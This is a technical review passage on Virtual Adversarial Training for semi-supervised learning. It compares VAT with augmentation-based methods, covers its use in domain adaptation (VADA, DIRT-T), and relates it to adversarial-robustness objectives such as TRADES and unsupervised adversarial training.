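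Benchmarks also make tuning look easier than it is. The SVHN experiments used 7,325 labelled images to choose settings, over seven times the number used for training. By Hoeffding's inequality, nearly 20,000 labelled examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Oliver and colleagues found that they could not reliably tell the methods apart with a validation set a tenth the size of the training set. This matters for VAT because its radius does not carry over between datasets. They chose a radius of 6 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for SVHN.

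### Methods built on stronger augmentation

Two methods introduced in 2019, MixMatch and Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), had far lower errors than VAT. In *MixMatch*, Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) re-tuned VAT and the other older methods on nearly the same setup as Oliver and colleagues. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) tested UDA on the same type of network and took the VAT and MixMatch figures from Berthelot and colleagues. When Xie, Dai and colleagues reimplemented MixMatch, its errors were slightly higher than the published ones, so using the published figures did not favour UDA.

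| Labels | CIFAR-10: VAT | MixMatch | UDA | SVHN: VAT | MixMatch | UDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36.03 | 11.08 | 5.43 | 8.41 | 3.78 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 18.68 | 7.75 | 4.75 | 5.98 | 3.27 | 2.23 |
| 4,000 | 11.05 | 6.24 | 4.32 | 4.20 | 2.89 | 2.28 |

On CIFAR-10, UDA with 250 labels had about half the error of VAT with 4,000. VAT was still the best of the older methods at 250 CIFAR-10 labels, where Mean Teacher's error was 47.32%. On SVHN, after additional tuning, Mean Teacher had lower error than VAT at every label count.

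MixMatch makes two randomly flipped and cropped copies of each unlabelled image, averages the predictions on them, and sharpens the average. With its standard setting, sharpening turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.84 and 0.16. It then applies MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. Training on these blends pushes the prediction to change evenly along the line between two images, however far apart they are.

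UDA is closer to VAT. Like VAT, it computes a prediction on an unlabelled image, holds it fixed, and trains the network to give the same prediction on an altered copy. It alters the copy with RandAugment, which applies two operations picked at random from a list of 15, such as rotating, shearing or changing the colours. UDA also sharpens the target prediction, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it skips any image for which no class has a probability above 0.8.

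*FixMatch* (2020) simplifies this approach. As *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) describes it, FixMatch takes the most probable class of a weakly altered image as a pseudo-label. If that prediction is confident enough, it trains the network to predict the same class on a strongly altered copy. Qi and Luo explain that the pseudo-label comes from the weaker alteration because that prediction is more likely to be right. The 2026 paper still uses FixMatch as its example of recent methods, and tries three confidence thresholds for each task because the threshold can affect the results substantially.

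### What each method holds constant

VAT keeps the prediction stable under small changes to the input in every direction, while UDA and FixMatch keep it stable under much larger changes, but only those already known to preserve the class. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes this as the difference between distance measured by a norm and semantic distance.

Enlarging VAT's radius would not make up the difference. Suppose every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image is 0.25 above or below mid-grey, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inverting the colours, one of RandAugment's operations, changes each value by 0.5 and moves the image an L2 distance of 27.7. A ball of that radius also contains a blank grey image, which is only 13.9 away. VAT would have to keep the prediction the same for the grey image too, while UDA can train on the inverted image without training on the grey one.

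Xie and colleagues attribute UDA's advantage over VAT to its more varied and realistic alterations, noting that VAT's perturbations often contain fine patterns that real images lack. But UDA also sharpens its targets and skips uncertain images, which could explain part of the advantage. In a more informative experiment with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, UDA had an error of 10.94% using only crops and flips, 5.43% using Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and 4.32% using RandAugment. With only crops and flips, UDA did about as well as VAT, which had an error of 11.05%, so most of the gain seems to come from the stronger alterations.

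MixMatch also depended on one component. Without MixUp, its error with 250 CIFAR-10 labels rose from 11.80% to 39.11%, slightly worse than VAT's 36.03%.

Xie and colleagues explain the benefit of strong augmentation with an argument like the chain argument for VAT. They link two inputs if an alteration can turn one into the other, and assume that a label spreads along the links to every input it can reach. If the linked groups contain shares $P_1, P_2, \dots$ of the data, the chance that $m$ random labels leave a new input without one is

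$$\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m.$$

If 250 labelled examples are drawn at random from ten equal groups, the chance that a given group has none is practically zero. With a thousand equal groups, it is 78%. Stronger alterations connect more inputs, so there are fewer groups to label. However, the model assumes that alterations never change the true class, and strong ones sometimes do. Xie and colleagues had to balance variety against this risk when they generated paraphrases for text.

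### Networks that start from pretraining

All the networks in the comparisons between VAT, MixMatch and UDA were trained from scratch. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 semi-supervised methods on pretrained networks. The benchmark covers 15 classification datasets, five each of images, text and audio, most of them with two different numbers of labels. Two of the methods ran only on images, so the rankings for text and audio cover 12 methods.

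| Data | VAT's rank | VAT's mean error | Lowest mean error | Tests where VAT did worse than labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | joint 12th of 14 | 34.55 | 26.43 | 1 of 9 |
| Text | 8th of 12 | 33.50 | 28.23 | 3 of 10 |
| Audio | 9th of 12 | 34.67 | 23.39 | 4 of 9 |

Across the three kinds of data, VAT did worse than training on the labelled examples alone in 8 of 28 tests. FixMatch did worse in one test, and three newer methods did worse in none.

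Pretraining greatly reduced VAT's error on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When trained from scratch with four labels per class, VAT barely learned anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that so few labels cannot guide the unlabelled images into the right clusters. With a pretrained vision transformer, VAT's error was 21.29%, compared with 26.08% for training on the labelled images alone, 19.48% for FixMatch and 16.80% for the best method.

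The audio results varied most. On Keyword Spotting, a set of recordings of spoken words, VAT had the lowest error of all 12 methods. With five labels per class, its error was 2.18%, about the same as training with every label. On GTZAN, a collection of music clips in ten genres, VAT had an error of 79.51% with ten labels per class, far worse than the 52.16% from training on the labelled clips alone. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two datasets.

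Newer methods do not always keep their advantage on pretrained networks either. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) compares several of them with self-training. In one set of results, self-training had an average accuracy of 52.5% over 12 tests, compared with 47.7% for FixMatch and 48.5% for SoftMatch, a later variant that replaces the confidence threshold with weights. These figures are not direct evidence about VAT, but they suggest that rankings from networks trained from scratch do not reliably predict rankings on pretrained ones.

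### Unlabelled data from other classes

Benchmarks normally draw the labelled and unlabelled images from the same classes, but unlabelled images collected from the internet may belong to other classes. To test the effect of this mismatch, Oliver and colleagues trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labels per class. They drew the unlabelled images from four classes and varied how many of those four were animal classes.

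All the methods got worse as the overlap between the labelled and unlabelled classes shrank, and unlabelled images from the wrong classes could make a network less accurate than one trained on the labelled images alone. Oliver and colleagues did not re-tune the methods for these tests, so a lower weight on the unlabelled data might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to experiments that keep the size of the unlabelled set fixed. Adding images from unknown classes then means removing images from known ones, and the loss of those useful images could explain the drop in accuracy. Oliver and colleagues kept the size fixed, so their experiment cannot separate the two possible causes. But the objection does not affect their finding that some networks did worse with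 unlabelled images than without any.

He and colleagues kept all the unlabelled images from known classes and added others from unknown classes. On CIFAR-10, the first five of the ten classes were known, with 100 labels in total. The CIFAR-100 tests used 1,000 labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on the known classes with none of the images from unknown classes and with all of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100, none | CIFAR-100, all |
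|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| VAT | 71.0 | 63.9 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 63.8 | 44.3 | 31.7 |

VAT lost 7 points on CIFAR-10 but stayed above the baseline. On CIFAR-100 it lost 4 points and fell below the baseline. FixMatch and FlexMatch, a version with adjustable thresholds, lost far more. He and colleagues attribute this to FixMatch's fixed threshold, but FreeMatch, which adapts its threshold as FlexMatch does, fell even further on CIFAR-10, from 76.0% to 44.0%. MixMatch lost less than VAT, falling from 73.1% to 67.6%.

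VAT's accuracy also varied with the kind of unfamiliar image added. When He and colleagues added a smaller number of images from a single unknown CIFAR-10 class, accuracy was between 60.6% and 65.7%, depending on the class. When they instead added handwritten digits from MNIST, which look nothing like the photographs, accuracy was between 56.4% and 58.1%, below the baseline in every case.

These results probably understate what the newer methods can do. MixMatch's 73.1% came from five classes with 20 labels each, whereas Berthelot and colleagues had reached 88.9% on all ten classes with 25 labels each. The experiments by He and colleagues used a different network and toolkit, and in them FixMatch did no better than the baseline even without unknown classes. They support the claim that VAT tolerates some unfamiliar images more strongly than the claim that it is a better choice than a well-tuned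 FixMatch.

### When VAT is still worth its cost

The case for VAT is strongest when no one knows which alterations preserve an input's class. UDA needs effective alterations, and its users usually choose ones that already work on the dataset. VAT needs only the gradient with respect to the input, though this takes extra computation.

Miyato and colleagues tested VAT on MNIST with 100 labels. Their network treated the 784 pixels as an unordered list, and the task ruled out any use of the image's layout, so they could not shift or rotate the digits. VAT did far better than random perturbations, with an error of 1.36%. Four other methods had lower errors, between 0.93% and 1.32%, but they needed a generative model or a special network structure.

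*FixMatch*, which introduced a newer method, also tested VAT in place of that method's strong image alterations. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the combination had a much lower error than VAT alone, so confident pseudo-labels can help even without image-specific alterations. The test used photographs, so it does not show how well the combination works on data for which no good alterations exist.

In the audio benchmark, whose networks took raw sound waves as input, VAT was the best method on spoken words but did much worse on music than training without unlabelled data. A user therefore needs enough labelled examples to compare the two, as well as to choose VAT's radius.

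## Results when the test data come from a new domain

In most of the tests so far, the labelled, unlabelled and test examples came from the same collection. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the labelled examples come from a source domain, such as computer-generated traffic signs, but the classifier has to work in a target domain, such as photographs of real signs, for which only unlabelled inputs are available during training. The ordinary loss therefore measures errors only in the source domain. VAT and the entropy term need no labels, so they can be computed directly on the target inputs. Shu and colleagues used this idea in two methods, Virtual Adversarial Domain Adaptation (VADA) and a follow-up stage called DIRT-T.

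### Why matching features is not enough

The usual approach at the time was domain adversarial training, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed in 2015 with a network called DANN. A feature extractor turns inputs into features, and a classifier trained on the source labels predicts classes from them. A discriminator learns to predict each input's domain from its features, and the feature extractor trains against it until the two domains' features look alike. If the classifier works on the source features, it should then also work on the target features.

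Shu and colleagues show how feature matching can fail if the feature extractor is flexible enough. Suppose both domains contain equal numbers of 3s and 8s, and no input could belong to both domains. The extractor can give one feature to source 3s and target 8s, and another to source 8s and target 3s. The features match perfectly and the source error is zero, but every target prediction is wrong. Shu and colleagues assume an extractor with unlimited capacity, and they suggest that feature matching often works in practice because real convolutional networks have limited capacity.

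A DANN that adapted from MNIST to SVHN had a milder version of the problem. Matching the domains' features two layers closer to the output reduced their estimated divergence from 0.486 to 0.012. Source accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 97.0%, but target accuracy fell from 60.3% to 40.0%.

### The VADA objective

VADA adds the VAT penalty and the entropy term to domain adversarial training. It minimises

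$$\mathcal{L}_y(\mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_d\,\mathcal{L}_d(\mathcal{D}_s,\mathcal{D}_t) + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_v(\mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_t\big[\mathcal{L}_v(\mathcal{D}_t) + \mathcal{L}_c(\mathcal{D}_t)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the source data and $\mathcal{D}_t$ the target data.

- $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the negative log-likelihood of the source labels. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign.)
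- $\mathcal{L}_d$ measures how well the best discriminator separates the two domains' features.
- $\mathcal{L}_v$ is the VAT penalty, which VADA can apply to each domain with its own weight.
- $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the conditional entropy of the predictions on target inputs.

The entropy minimisation and VAT terms push the decision boundary out of dense regions of target data, with VAT providing the smoothness that entropy minimisation needs. Neither term identifies which class a target cluster belongs to. They tend to correct the rest of a cluster when the source labels and feature matching have already put most of it on the right side of the boundary, but they can make the whole cluster wrong when most of it starts on the wrong side.

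In most experiments, Shu and colleagues applied instance normalisation, which removes differences in brightness and contrast by rescaling each colour channel of an image to mean zero and standard deviation one. They chose $\lambda_d$ from 0 and 0.01, $\lambda_s$ from 0 and 1, and $\lambda_t$ from 0.01 and 0.1. For some tasks they set $\lambda_d$ to zero, so VADA did no feature matching and amounted to semi-supervised training with unlabelled data from another domain.

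Normalisation mattered most for adapting from MNIST to SVHN. Without it, the entropy term quickly drove the network to a degenerate solution on the target data, so Shu and colleagues had to remove that term from VADA, though they kept the VAT penalty there. This version reached 47.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the full objective on normalised images.

### Refining the boundary with DIRT-T

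A VADA network has to classify both domains, and the best boundary for the source data may cut through a target cluster. DIRT-T, short for Decision-boundary Iterative Refinement Training with a Teacher, therefore starts from the trained VADA network and drops the source data and the discriminator. In round $n$ it minimises

$$\lambda_t\big[\mathcal{L}_v(\mathcal{D}_t)+\mathcal{L}_c(\mathcal{D}_t)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\theta_{n-1})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,\theta_n)\big)\Big].$$

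The new term compares the predictions of two networks at the same input, whereas the KL divergence in the VAT penalty compares one network's predictions at two inputs. One of the two networks is the current one, with parameters $\theta_n$, and the other is a "teacher", the network from the end of the previous round. A round usually lasts 5,000 training steps.

Shu and colleagues use a loss term that limits the change in predictions, because a small change in the weights can move the decision boundary a long way. The term also discourages the network from confidently putting every target input in one class, which nothing else in the loss does once the source labels are gone. However, because each round has a new teacher, the term limits how fast the predictions change but not how far they can eventually drift.

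When Shu and colleagues removed the teacher term, accuracy fell immediately for adaptation from STL-10, another set of small photographs, to CIFAR-10. For adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, whose digits form clear clusters, accuracy rose at first but later dropped sharply whenever the predictions changed abruptly.

### VADA with and without VAT

Shu and colleagues tested how much VAT contributes on seven tasks. Five use digits or traffic signs, and two use the nine classes that CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, the synthetic digits come from computer fonts, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target test set, with instance-normalised input throughout.

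| Source → target | Source only | DANN | VADA without VAT | VADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9 | 60.6 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 94.9 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 86.2 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 71.4 |

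VAT raised accuracy on six tasks and lowered it by 0.8 points on one, CIFAR-10 → STL-10. The average gain is 3.4 points, but nearly half of the total gain comes from SVHN → MNIST, where feature matching alone had done worse than training on the source data. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so the smallest differences, including the drop on STL-10, could be due to chance.

If the smoothness argument is right, entropy minimisation should work better with VAT, and the results mostly support this. The evidence is fairly specific for MNIST → MNIST-M, SVHN → MNIST and STL-10 → CIFAR-10. On these three tasks the chosen weight on the source VAT penalty, $\lambda_s$, was zero, so the gains of 1.9, 11.4 and 2.8 points came from the penalty on target inputs alone. On the other four tasks VADA also applied VAT to the source data, which may have helped simply by improving the source classifier.

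Shu and colleagues repeated the test for DIRT-T, except on CIFAR-10 → STL-10, where they considered the target training set too small to estimate the entropy reliably. The middle column below shows results for a VADA network trained without VAT, with the VAT penalty added only during refinement.

| Source → target | No VAT in either stage | VAT in DIRT-T only | VAT in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 94.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
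| SVHN → MNIST | 96.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 68.6 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 94.4 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 73.3 |

Adding VAT during refinement helped on all six tasks. On SVHN → MNIST, even refinement without VAT raised accuracy from 83.1% to 96.3%, above the 94.5% that VADA reached with VAT. But on MNIST → SVHN, adding VAT only during refinement left accuracy 6.7 points below the full method. A likely reason is that refinement can improve the boundary around a cluster but cannot correct a cluster that starts out mostly in the wrong class.

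None of these results measures where the decision boundary lies. Shu and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, in which target features form tighter groups after VADA and DIRT-T, are only indirect evidence. They also conclude that both VAT and the entropy term are essential on six tasks, but their ablation doesn't test VAT without the entropy term. That test would show whether VAT helps by making entropy minimisation reliable, as proposed, or mainly on its own.

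The accuracies also depend on labels that an unsupervised method is not supposed to have. For each task, Shu and colleagues chose the weights using 1,000 labelled target examples. They report that little tuning was necessary and recommend default values, but someone who had those labels could also train on them. In Oliver and colleagues' experiments, VAT and the entropy term reached about 94.7% on SVHN with 1,000 training labels, while DIRT-T reached 76.5% with training labels from MNIST. The comparison is rough because Oliver and colleagues used a different network and thousands more labelled images for tuning.

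### Recognising activities from Wi-Fi signals

Shu and colleagues also tried VADA on non-image data, using recordings of how a Wi-Fi signal changes as a person moves around a room. The classifier had to recognise seven activities, such as walking, sitting down and falling. The labelled data came from one room and the test data from another. Training on the first room alone gave 35.7% accuracy, DANN 38.0% and VADA 53.0%.

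For this task, the discriminator term and the source-side VAT penalty both had zero weight. VADA's 15-point lead over DANN therefore came entirely from the VAT and entropy terms on the target data, but without a run that omits VAT, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

DIRT-T also scored 53.0%. Shu and colleagues say this is because VADA had already moved the boundary out of dense regions of the target data, and their plots show strong clustering. Yet nearly half the predictions were wrong, so many clusters must have been assigned the wrong class or contained several activities. Moving the boundary further from the data would correct neither error.

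### VAT on pretrained image networks

In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) later isolated the effect of VAT by adding it to CDAN, a version of domain adversarial training whose discriminator also takes the class predictions into account. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and images from Office-Home, which contains 65 classes in four styles.

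| Source → target | CDAN | CDAN with VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Art → clip art | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| Clip art → product photographs | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| Real-world photographs → clip art | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| Product photographs → clip art | 55.3 | 54.4 |

The average gain from VAT is 0.3 points. The paper reports 0.9, using a baseline average of 59.2%, but the four baseline accuracies average 59.8%. Rangwani and colleagues conclude that VAT gives no significant consistent gain here. Their own method, which smooths the source loss under small changes to the weights instead of the inputs, improved all four accuracies, raising the average to 61.6%.

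This objective combined the source loss with feature matching and had no entropy term, so it is close to the run missing from the VADA ablation. The weak result would make sense if VAT helps mainly when combined with entropy minimisation, but pretraining and the harder images could explain it equally well.

### Choosing which target examples to label

In active domain adaptation, the user can pay for a few target labels and has to decide which inputs to label. Rangwani's thesis, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, uses virtual adversarial perturbations for this choice as well as for training. For each unlabelled image, the method runs the search from $N$ random starting directions and computes

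$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r_i)\big) + \sum_{i\neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x+r_i)\,\|\,p(x+r_j)\big)\Big],$$

where $p(x)$ stands for the predicted class probabilities at $x$. The score is high if small perturbations change the prediction a lot, and especially if they lead to different classes. The repeated starts produce such variety mainly because the search is imperfect, since fully converged searches would normally differ only in sign.

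This quantity has a weight of 0.5 in an image's final score. The rest of the score depends on how much the image differs from those already chosen and how typical it is of the unlabelled set. Without these additions, the method could use its budget on near-duplicates or outliers.

Training uses the VADA objective with the new target labels added to the source labels. The thesis gives all layers the same learning rate and replaces VADA's averaging of weights over time with a cap on the size of the gradients. On Office-31, a dataset of office-object images, the method adapted from webcam pictures to Amazon product images in five rounds, each adding labels for 2% of the target training images. Accuracy reached 81.8%, about 15 points higher than without target labels.

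The revised training beat the original VADA by at least five points in every round of that task. Both versions include VAT, so the improvement comes from the changes to the optimisation. The chapter also tests DANN in the same role, but DANN lacks both the VAT penalty and the entropy term, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of VAT either.

### Time series

VAT is still used for domain adaptation. *CPDA* (Ott and Mutschler, 2026) applies it to time series such as motion-sensor recordings, where the domains are often different people. The method matches the features of each class separately, so that one person's walking is not aligned with another's stair climbing. This requires classes for the target examples, which the method takes from the network's predicted probabilities. It adds VAT on both domains to make these predictions more stable, along with an entropy term that also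 rewards variety in the predicted classes.

The method was compared with 30 others, including DIRT-T, on 13 datasets and with three kinds of network. On HHAR, a set of phone and watch recordings of physical activities, and on a set of brain recordings labelled by sleep stage, it was more accurate than DIRT-T in four of the six comparisons, with differences ranging from 1.1 points below to 1.7 points above. The gaps on uWave, a set of hand gestures, are less reliable because two of the three DIRT-T results match another method's accuracy and F1 score to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

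DIRT-T also uses VAT, so these comparisons do not isolate VAT's effect. Ott and Mutschler set the weight of the VAT penalty to 0.1 after also trying 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25. They tried a weight of zero for the entropy term and for one component of the feature matching, but not for VAT.

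## How the penalty relates to adversarial training

The tests of VAT so far measured accuracy on unaltered inputs. When deliberate tampering is expected, robust accuracy matters more. This is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after the worst perturbation an attacker is allowed to choose. VAT's penalty is also relevant to robust accuracy, because part of the error under attack does not depend on labels.

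### Splitting the error under attack

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the robust error as the probability that the classifier gets some point in the ball around an input wrong. (This is a different group from the one that derived the Fisher information formula.) The ball includes the input itself, so there are two ways to fail. Either the classifier gets the unaltered input wrong, or it gets that input right and changes its answer somewhere else in the ball. No input can do both, so the probabilities add up exactly. Writing $C$ for the predicted class,

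$$\text{robust error} = \Pr[C(x)\neq y] + \Pr[C(x)=y \text{ and } C(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ in the ball}].$$

The first term is the clean error. Zhang and colleagues call the second term the boundary error, because it counts correctly classified inputs that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

The boundary error still contains the label $y$. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, remove it by counting every input whose predicted class changes within the ball, whether or not the original prediction was right:

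$$\text{robust error} \le \Pr[C(x)\neq y] + \Pr[C(x')\neq C(x) \text{ for some } x' \text{ in the ball}].$$

The last term is called the smoothness loss, and estimating it requires only a classifier and unlabelled inputs. The sum is now an upper bound, because an input that is both misclassified and unstable counts twice, but the excess is at most the clean error.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 87% of clean test images and 46% of attacked ones. Its robust error of 54% consists of 13 points of clean error and 41 points of boundary error. On the training images, however, its accuracy under attack was close to 100%. The network had therefore learned to be stable around the images it trained on but not around new ones. Training on more images, even unlabeled ones, might help it to be stable around new images too.

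### The TRADES objective

A count of errors has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace both terms with smooth losses. They call the resulting method TRADES. In the two-class version, a score $f(x)$ gives the class by its sign, $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and training minimises the average of

$$\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x'}\,\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a decreasing loss that is at least 1 at zero, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the user chooses. If some $x'$ in the ball has a different class from $x$, the product $f(x)f(x')$ is negative or zero and the second term is at least 1. Its average is therefore at least as large as the smoothness loss.

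Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the robust error from these two terms, and show that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every distribution and classifier. They also checked the bound on a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s. It exceeded the robust error by about 0.6 percentage points, which they call very small, but the robust error was itself only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

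For more than two classes, TRADES uses the usual loss on the label plus a divergence between two predictions. On a labelled example, the objectives of TRADES and VAT are

$$\text{TRADES:}\quad -\ln p(y\mid x,\theta) + \beta\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+r,\theta)\big),$$

$$\text{VAT:}\quad -\ln p(y\mid x,\theta) + \alpha\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+r,\theta)\big),$$

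with $\beta=1/\lambda$. The TRADES paper allows either order of the two predictions. According to Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the released code puts the clean prediction first, as VAT does. Apart from the norm and the frozen parameters $\hat\theta$, the formulas are the same.

The objective in ordinary adversarial training has only one term, the loss on the correct label at the perturbed input. Zhang and colleagues point out that this term can be a loose bound on the robust error and gives the user no way to weigh clean error against boundary error.

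The two methods differ more in how people use them:

| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Clean accuracy with few labels | Accuracy under attack |
| Norm | L2 | L-infinity |
| Radius on CIFAR-10 | 10, between whitened images | 0.031, on pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Search | One round of power iteration | 10 projected gradient steps |
| Weight of the penalty | 1 | 1 or 6 |
| Unlabelled data | Yes | None in the original experiments |
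| Prediction at the clean input | Held constant | Free to move with the weights |

The whitening makes the radii hard to compare. Between unwhitened images, the TRADES radius allows an L2 distance of up to 1.7.

In both TRADES and VAT, the divergence has zero gradient at the clean input, so TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel. The gradient at the noisy input is approximately the Hessian times the noise, so the first step is close to a round of power iteration, except that it uses the signs of the gradient instead of its rescaled values. Later steps use the gradient of the actual divergence at the current point, so TRADES depends much less than VAT on the quadratic approximation.

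Zhang and colleagues distinguish their method from VAT and other earlier penalties partly by its theoretical guarantee. But the theorem covers the two-class loss with an exact maximum, and they describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic. They also note that the second term needs no labels and could use unlabelled data, as VAT had already been doing for four years.

### From a small penalty to a stable class

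The earlier bound on a single class probability, from Pinsker's inequality, also limits when the predicted class can change. If the KL divergence from the clean prediction is at most 0.02 nats throughout the ball, no class probability can move by more than $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$. The gap between the top two classes can then shrink by at most 0.2, which happens when the top class loses 0.1 and the second gains 0.1. If the gap at the clean input is larger than 0.2, the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball.

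An input with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 has a gap of 0.3 and must keep its class everywhere in the ball, while one with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 may change class. In general, an input with a gap of $m$ keeps its class if the divergence stays below $m^2/2$. This threshold is nearly exact when the two probabilities are close. For example, moving a prediction from (0.6, 0.4) to even odds requires a divergence of 0.0201, and the inequality gives 0.02.

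A low VAT penalty at the end of training does not establish the premise of this argument. One reason is that power iteration can miss the worst perturbation in the ball, so the measured divergence may be far below the true maximum, as in the logistic example when the search returned the wrong sign.

The penalty is also an average over inputs. If every prediction is (0.9, 0.1), changing the predicted class requires a divergence of about 0.37 nats, so an average worst-case divergence of 0.02 nats still allows the class to change for about 5% of inputs.

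Finally, VAT computes the penalty at training inputs, and a small penalty there can be weak evidence of robustness on new images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES, and it withstood their attack on 91% of training images but only 49% of test images.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues use unlabelled inputs to reduce the smoothness loss directly. Their method, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), adds a loss on unlabelled inputs to ordinary adversarial training on the labelled ones. Its two main versions differ in where they get the target for an unlabelled input.

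With online targets, the network's current prediction serves as the target, and the loss is the VAT penalty with an L-infinity ball and a 10-step search. Uesato and colleagues also adapted VAT to that ball with a single gradient-sign step, and the resulting networks were less robust. They take this as evidence that a stronger search matters for robustness, even though one round is enough for clean accuracy.

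Their search treats the most probable class as the true label and looks for a perturbation that makes the network predict a different class, rather than one that maximizes the KL divergence. If a random start happens to raise the probability of the most probable class, maximizing the divergence would raise it further and move the input away from the decision boundary. Power iteration has the same sign problem. Attacking the predicted class avoids this and worked better in their experiments. The training loss is still a KL divergence.

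The other version uses fixed pseudo-labels. A base classifier, trained normally on the labelled examples, assigns a class to every unlabelled input, and adversarial training then treats these classes as real labels. Uesato and colleagues call them "fixed targets" because they stay the same throughout training, whereas VAT's target is constant only while the gradient is computed. UAT++ combines the two versions by adding their losses and using the same perturbation for both.

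Pseudo-labels are often wrong, so Uesato and colleagues tested how much the errors matter. When 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the network was still 6.3 points more accurate under attack than the best one trained without unlabelled data. In ordinary training, each extra point of pseudo-label error lowered clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. They conclude that the unlabelled data mainly reduce the smoothness loss. This is plausible because a network that learns to predict "cat" throughout the ball around a picture of a dog is still stable there.

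### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues independently arrived at almost the same method, which they call robust self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples in the normal way.
2. Use it to give each unlabelled input a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a loss designed for robustness, usually with less weight on the pseudo-labelled inputs.

Robust self-training uses the TRADES loss with $\beta=6$ in its last step. The pseudo-label enters only the first term of this loss. The second term is the label-free divergence, so robust self-training amounts to a VAT-like penalty plus a classification loss on labels predicted by a separate model.

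Carmon and colleagues tested how much the pseudo-labels help by removing them and applying only the divergence to the unlabelled images. With the same network and the same 500,000 extra images, accuracy was about six points lower, both under attack and on clean images. They suggest that the pseudo-labels were a good direct signal because they came from a classifier with 96% accuracy, and that a robust network's own predictions are poorer targets because it never becomes that accurate on clean images.

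A variant of robust self-training replaces the worst perturbation with Gaussian noise, which makes the penalty similar to RPT's. The final classifier labels an input by a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it. When the majority is clear, an existing theorem gives a certified L2 radius within which no perturbation can change the outcome of the vote. VAT provides no such guarantee for individual inputs. However, the guarantee covers only the vote, not the network's single prediction, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

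### Collapse to uniform predictions

Freezing the clean prediction can matter a great deal on unlabelled data. When Uesato and colleagues trained a network with neither a fixed copy of the parameters for the target nor fixed pseudo-labels, it learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images. It fitted the training labels well, but its test accuracy was close to chance even without an attack. On labelled data, training worked with or without a frozen target. They say they examined this less carefully than their main results.

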